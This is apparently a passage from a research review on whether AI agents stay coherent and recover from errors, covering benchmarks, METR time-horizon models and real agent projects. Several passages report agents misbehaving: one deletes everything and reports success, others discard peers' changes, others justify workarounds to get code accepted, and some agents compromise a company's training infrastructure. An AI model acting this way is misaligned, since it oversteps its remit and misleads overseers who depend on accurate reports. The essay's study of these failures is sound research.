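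How well an agent recovers may depend largely on whether it can see that something went wrong. An agent that gets an error message can try again, but an outdated price looks just like a correct one. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) altered tool use in 15,456 test cases and found that agents that did well on the unaltered versions did much worse, especially when it changed what the tools returned. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), each call has a 23 per cent chance of a visible fault, such as a timeout, and a 17 per cent chance of a silent one, such as incomplete data. The benchmark also supplies alternative tools, so that an agent can, for example, look up a product by name if the lookup by number fails. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) includes tools whose required inputs change, and replays the same faults for every agent to keep the comparison fair.

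### Instructions that are incomplete or change midway

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say he needs three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours.

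The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 97 to 73 per cent on programming and from 93 to 46 per cent on database queries. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

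Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. A model's best attempts at a task got only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that solution after new information contradicted it. Restating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59 to 77 per cent, still below the 93 per cent it scored with the complete instruction. As with Cheng and colleagues' drafts, a model's earlier answers seem to make its later ones worse even when it has all the information.

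More capable models did not keep more of their performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 66 per cent of its original performance, and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 63 per cent. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, kept 64 and 61 per cent. This counts against Schulman's second claim, at least for models from early 2025. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a later round of tests by Laban's team, in which the drop was 33 per cent, down from 39. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

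*ToolTurns* (2026) found smaller losses in dialogues with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. However, the language model that judged the answers couldn't see the evidence from earlier requests, which may have lowered the later scores.

In Laban and Hayashi's test the missing information always arrives eventually, but in real work the agent may have to ask for it. *LHAW* (2026) deletes details from long, well-specified tasks and runs agents on the altered versions to find out which omissions always cause failure and which ones agents can fill in themselves. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models behave very differently on LHAW's 285 variants, and asking questions generally recovers only part of the lost performance.

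Users also change their minds. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), voice agents delivered all the required results in an average of 80 per cent of cases when the request stayed the same, 74 per cent when the user withdrew a task, 68 per cent when the user changed the priorities, and 59 per cent when the user added a task. After a withdrawal, one agent, GPT Live, still delivered everything required in 90 per cent of cases, but it left out the result of the withdrawn task in only 40 per cent.

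### Rare inputs

LeCun and Schulman disagreed most directly about inputs that hardly occur in the training data, and the evidence is thinnest on this question. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that small language models understand sentences much less well as the words in them become rarer. Models of the same size handled rare words better after training on 100 million words instead of 10 million. That fits Schulman's view that pre-training helps with unusual cases, but these models were trained on a tiny fraction of the text used for commercial models, and they performed no long tasks.

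In Dai and Fan's experiment, replacing the repeated letter or the separator changed the length at which several larger models failed at counting, even though the counting rule stayed the same. These models had apparently not learned a single counting method that works for any symbol.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

Irreversible actions need a different kind of test because the best response is often to stop and ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave 13 agents the same tasks with either a reversible or an irreversible action. In one version, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when they could undo the action. Some agents therefore take reversibility into account, but not dependably. In another version with an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead even though a second record also matched the request. In 63 per cent of those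 attempts, it told the user about the other match only after cancelling.

In a more drastic case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction changed from archiving a single file to deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success.

Damage of this kind can matter even if it is rare in any one task. If an agent does irreversible harm in 5 per cent of attempts, a single trial will miss it 95 per cent of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) criticises one-off audits for this reason. Its benchmark counts damage, meaning irreversible changes outside the agent's remit, separately from ordinary failures such as wrong but authorised changes.

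*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an irreversible action, better tools can reduce the harm but a better model can't. This is true after the action, but a better model might have avoided taking it.

### Going back to an earlier state

If models struggle to recover because their mistakes have lasting effects, undoing those effects should help. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's files and context at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can restore both to an earlier point and keep a short note about what went wrong.

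They tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden requirements that a program checks in order. After each submission, the agent learns only about the first requirement it has not met, and the attempt ends if it fails the same requirement five times in a row. Every task can be solved without backtracking.

In one example, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and preserve six deliberately broken files. Working normally, GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. It made replacements, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch restored the files but erased the repairs each time, and an agent using this method did not succeed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the model returned to just before the harmful command and met all ten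 requirements.

GPT-5.4 benefited greatly across the whole benchmark. The table also shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system.

| GPT-5.4 on MettleBench | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Rewinds the context but not the files | 43.9 |
| Rewinds the files but not the context | 65.9 |
| Rewinds both but keeps no note | 51.2 |

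Restoring only the files brought a small gain. This fits the finding that past errors in the context cause new ones, but the gain may also have been small because the context then described changes that no longer existed. Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent had lost its record of changes that were still in the files.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 attempts in which GPT-5.4 had got stuck and continued each one twice, once with rewinding and once without, with the same advice to try something different. The agent completed 30 per cent of them with rewinding and 8 per cent without. In roughly a fifth of these cases, the model could finish the task, but not from the state it had created. Even with rewinding, 70 per cent remained unsolved, so recovery also depends on finding a better approach.

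The gain is this large partly because many of the chosen tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. AgentRewind also relies on external checks to detect when the agent is stuck, and it can't undo network requests or anything else that happened outside the working folder.

GPT-5.4 used rewinding well even though Zhuang and colleagues had not trained it to, whereas the much smaller agent that Ye and colleagues trained with GRPO gained nothing from just having access to it. This could be because stronger models need less practice at recovering, but the tasks and feedback also differed, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 on similar situations. Most comparisons between finished models are uncertain for the same kind of reason. Without rewinding, seven models completed between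 28.0 and 73.2 per cent of MettleBench, but they differ in size, pre-training data and fine-tuning as well as in reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to test the same model before and after it, as Zhu and colleagues did with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

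## Measurements of how long a task models can finish

Comparisons between finished models are more informative when many models attempt the same tasks over several years. METR runs such a comparison and measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, so researchers have also used its data to study whether agents recover from mistakes during long tasks.

### From success rates to a time horizon

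METR gives professionals and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times that the professionals took when they succeeded. If one took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

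$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's general level of ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the LessWrong user tdko quotes 25 minutes for its 80% horizon. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. GPT-5 would therefore succeed about 36% of the time on a task of four and a half hours.

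A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals start without knowing the code, so their times resemble a new hire's rather than those of someone who has worked on the project for years.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so it requires coherence and error recovery. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which fits Schulman's diagnosis from the year before.

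### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

| Model | 50% time horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | Current |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours | Current |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | Current |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours | Current |

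In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon on the new suite was 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 and a half hours to about 12.

Even that figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the 16 hours are a lower bound set by the test.

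The rate of growth is more certain than the individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

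METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

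### Ord's half-life

METR's curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, a constant hazard rate. Under this model, if task length is measured by the time a human would need, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, however much it has already done. Its 50% horizon is then its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

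The earlier formula for tasks on which every error is fatal puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to METR's 15, and 44 minutes for GPT-5, well above the reported 25.

Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail. He thought it also suggested that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". He called the results only suggestive.

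The human results in METR's data didn't fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give them a 0.4 per cent chance of success. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent because it halves the chance each time the task length doubles, when it should square the chance.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also noted that the curve combines people of different abilities.

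### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

$$S(t)=e^{-(\lambda t)^{k}},\qquad h(t)=k\lambda(\lambda t)^{k-1}$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at that point. $\lambda$ sets the general level of the hazard, and $k$ sets how it changes as the task goes on. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls.

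Hamilton found values of $k$ below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his hypothesis. He wrote that a formula with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, but that the consistency across models convinced him. He puts $k$ at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. The hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles at 0.6, and by about a third at 0.37.

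The table shows how much this changes the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical model ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

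With a falling hazard, the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicted, but worse on short ones. The worse performance on short tasks matters for work that needs high reliability. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, and about six years after it if $k$ is 0.6.

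The Weibull curve predicts people's success on very long tasks well (22 per cent at eight times the 50% horizon, where METR's data show a little over 20). But it probably exaggerates failure on short tasks, at least for people. It implies that a professional who can do ten-hour projects is 99 per cent reliable only for the first half-second of work, which is implausible.

For models, METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but not by enough to choose between them. METR's curve also implies a falling hazard for GPT-5, since it gives a success rate of 36 per cent at twice the 50% horizon, while a constant hazard would give 25 per cent. The two curves nearly agree in the middle, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and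 a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Better models had a lower $\lambda$ but roughly the same $k$, so their hazard was lower by about the same factor throughout a task. Ord had already drawn this conclusion in the web version of his essay, from METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate. Estimates for single models are noisy, though. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a $k$ closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. The fit gave it a $k$ typical of AI agents, which puzzled him.

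### Recovering agents or easier tasks

The hazard can fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the agent never recovers from a mistake, as in the earlier example. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. A falling hazard alone therefore doesn't show that agents fix their mistakes as they go, or that people do so better.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that it never recovers from an error. On easy tasks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour's worth of work, and on hard tasks a 10 per cent chance. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

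$$S(t)=0.5\times0.9^{t}+0.5\times0.1^{t}$$

| Hours of work done | Attempts that have not failed | Share of these on easy tasks | Chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 41% | 99% | 11% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 99.9% | 10% |

The hazard falls from 50 to 10 per cent only because the hard attempts fail early. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would have a $k$ below 1, which might be mistaken for evidence of a skill the agent doesn't have.

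METR's tasks do differ in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. If it had an even chance of solving each task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83 per cent of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60 per cent expected if only task length mattered.

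The choice of tasks can also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while at other lengths difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For a model with a horizon of a few minutes, the success rate therefore stops falling at around two minutes and starts falling again at around thirty. A curve fitted to this plateau can show a falling hazard. The plateau also means that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

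Company data from real research work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, the rate for the longer tasks would be about 21 per cent. But success also ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users. Because success varies so much between kinds of work, the slow decline with length is weak evidence that agents recover from errors.

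A constant hazard also doesn't imply poor recovery. In the earlier two-state model with some irreversible slips, recovery made the hazard about ten times lower but left it almost constant, so its effect would appear in $\lambda$ and hardly at all in $k$. The steady fall in $\lambda$ across METR's models could therefore come from better recovery, fewer mistakes, or both.

METR's data can't separate these possibilities, because the curve compares separate tasks of different lengths. A one-hour task isn't the first hour of a two-hour task, and the score doesn't show when an attempt went wrong. To measure recovery, researchers have to follow individual errors, as *When to Intervene?* did. A comparison with people would also have to account for differences between individuals, which may explain part of people's lower $k$.

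### Several causes of one trend

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. This is roughly what Schulman predicted. However, the trend began in 2019, years before developers trained language models on whole tasks with tools, so multi-step reinforcement learning can't explain all of it. Models in the series also differ in their pre-training, and no comparison between two of them isolates the effect of one kind of training.

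*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the faster growth since 2024 to rising spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow once such training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. But much of that training taught models to reason at length in a single reply, which improves performance on METR's tasks without giving them practice at acting over many steps.

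*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without letting it write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The paper estimates a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, far below the many hours that METR measured for leading models with reasoning. The tasks were different and the model was close to the limit of the test, so the gap only roughly indicates how much written reasoning contributes. Yet the same researchers had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so abilities that don't depend on longer reasoning have improved quickly too.

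The software around the model has also changed. METR chooses a set-up for each model after trials on a small group of tasks, and has used both general agent programs and the developers' own, such as Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR adapted its usual program for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Adapting the set-up is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but some of the measured progress may come from better tools and better handling of long records.

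Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. All the tasks behind METR's original trend were of that kind, so the trend may overstate what such training achieves in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of that gap reflects whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows the project may need far less time for the same task than METR's newcomers.

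## Agents at work: which failures remain

Agents now work on real projects for days at a time. Accounts of those projects give a better idea of which failures remain than time horizons do, because time horizons don't show what went wrong in failed attempts.

### Translating half a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner successfully used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at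 list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set up a program that worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. Separating the roles makes sense because a model's earlier reasoning can lead it to repeat a mistake.

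At first none of the new code worked. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. The agents then reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers. Eventually every test passed on all six platforms.

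The project depended on those tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could check the Rust version without changes. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The old code also defined what the new code should do, so the agents seldom had to work out what anyone wanted. Most errors produced a message, and the agents could usually undo a bad change.

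The port is weaker evidence of coherence than its length suggests. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, each on a small part, while a program handed out the tasks. By METR's standard, much of the port was many short tasks, not one long one. Sumner also monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the main run, several began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, agents wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such code. The agents fixed thousands of individual errors, but Sumner noticed these patterns and changed the process.

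The port also introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so the feature worked in test builds and failed for users. In another, an agent had entered a temporary value with a note that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary value stayed in the code and limited Bun to about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million.

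Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching his installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files. The other details come from Sumner, who works at Anthropic. He wrote about a project that succeeded, and nobody has published a count of comparable projects that failed.

### Research without an answer key

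Research projects rarely come with a test suite, although they can when the aim is to reproduce published results. On one benchmark of this kind, CORE-Bench, models went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something harder. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data.

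The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had 3,000 dollars' worth of model use, rented processors for experiments, access to the web, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. The same agent later got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, checked the statistics and found a mistake. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents were better at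 this kind of recovery than most of these experts expected, which fits Schulman's prediction.

The reviewers objected to the research itself. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, complained that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Both found the writing very hard to follow, but they thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

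The agents gave up those ideas too soon. The one working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents repeated experiments and added checks, but neither started over. Each could have given the problem to a fresh copy of the model without the failed attempts in its context.

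Each agent could also get feedback by sending its paper to a copy of the model that saw only the finished text. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the AI reviewer may not be a good judge of quality, since both papers were poor and it might have rejected any paper.

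Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of time or money doesn't explain the result well. The researchers also repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. That agent made the opposite mistake and used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper offered nothing new.

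Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Their instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. The experiment shows that capable agents can fail in this way, but not how often.

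### Work that people supervise

Company figures cover many more tasks but include much less detail about each one. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' agents performed. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were for. A researcher may have corrected a serious error, supplied a password or changed their mind. Some of the agents might have succeeded without help. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these may include much of the open-ended work that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment struggled with.

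In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, a rating of how much of its AI research and development Claude carried out. The company based the rating on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though people were still involved in every area.

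Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index also measures who does the work, so a project can still count as led by Claude even if a supervisor corrects three bad decisions. Asking staff directly also has problems. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

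Supervision takes people's time, and He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured part of this burden in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

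The company came close to the target in the tenth month. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers whose use of AI did not change at the time. They found that output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

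The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after acceptance. This is some evidence that quality held up, but a reviewer who only glances at a change will miss faults that take a long time to cause trouble. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not about the exact amount, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The company also gave staff unlimited use of the tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

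Evidence on how people review AI-written code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 2,135 AI-related software projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when the code came from an AI. At Anthropic, human review has become the limit on how fast the company can use new code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

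Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers to see how much of the extra code written with AI tools reached users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent, and releases by only 30 per cent.

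Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort that AI can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human effort. If both had equal weight, output at one stage would be

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of code that AI helps to produce, $H$ is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. Doubling the code would raise output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent, unless people also put in more work.

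The drop from commits to releases doesn't measure how often agents fail, because a release can contain more improvements than before and still count as one, and good code may be waiting for review. The study also covered four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but their total use in the first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

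### What causes the failures

None of these sources counts failures by cause. The table therefore shows which kinds of failure occur, but not how common each one is.

| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost thread | Agents acknowledged rules about length and exploration, then broke them | Documented by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Unrecovered error | Agents kept a failing approach through repeated rejections | Documented by Kirgis and colleagues |
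| Poor judgement of what matters | Agents drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets | Documented in the expert reviews |
| Misread intention | An agent asked for a detector argued that none could exist | Inferred, and open to other explanations |
| Missing local knowledge | AI raised output very little in older code | Inferred from He and colleagues' results |
| Missing access | People had to supply credentials and repair the agent's software | Documented by Kirgis and colleagues |

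The agents' work suffered somewhat because they lost track of requirements. Both research papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to the way agents condense their records as the context fills up. But a software fault wiped part of the context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the two papers failed in much the same way. Both agents also kept working on the assigned question for six days, so they were fairly coherent in the sense used so far. The experts rejected their work mainly for reasons other than a loss of coherence.

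The line between an unrecovered error and poor judgement is less clear. The agents dealt with nearly all problems that produced an error message, such as a crashed machine. But an unpromising research idea produces only weak results, and the agent has to decide whether to improve the experiment or abandon the idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became locked into early conclusions. The answer matters for Schulman's prediction because practice at recovering might teach an agent to drop a failing plan, but not necessarily to come up with a better one.

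Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's own figures, reports that the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures don't contradict the two rejections, because choosing a single step is a narrower skill than recognising that a whole project needs to start over.

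The evidence that agents misread intentions is weaker. The agent that argued that a detector was impossible may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood it and written the only paper it thought it could. Some of the interventions in OpenAI's data were probably clarifications, but the company doesn't report how many.

Missing local knowledge could plausibly explain why He and colleagues found the largest gains in code projects started since 2022 and almost none in older ones. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. It may also be more tangled, or use languages in which the tools are less capable. Sumner gave his agents some local knowledge in the three-hour discussion before the port began. Reports from OpenAI suggest that agents can find some of it themselves. Employees there say that agents are good at solving problems with the company's internal research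 systems, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. A central question in the debate about general capability is whether an agent can learn the rest on the job, as a new employee would.

Missing access only delayed the research agents, because people gave them the credentials they needed. People also patched the one software fault that the agents couldn't get past. Without this help, the agents might have stopped there, and the project would have counted as a failure instead of an engineering success. Persistence can also lead agents to exceed the limits of their task. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

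## Arguments over whether coherence is enough for general capability

The agents whose research papers the experts rejected failed despite staying on one goal. People in this debate use "coherence" in two different senses, and whether agents that last longer would come closer to general capability depends partly on which sense is meant.

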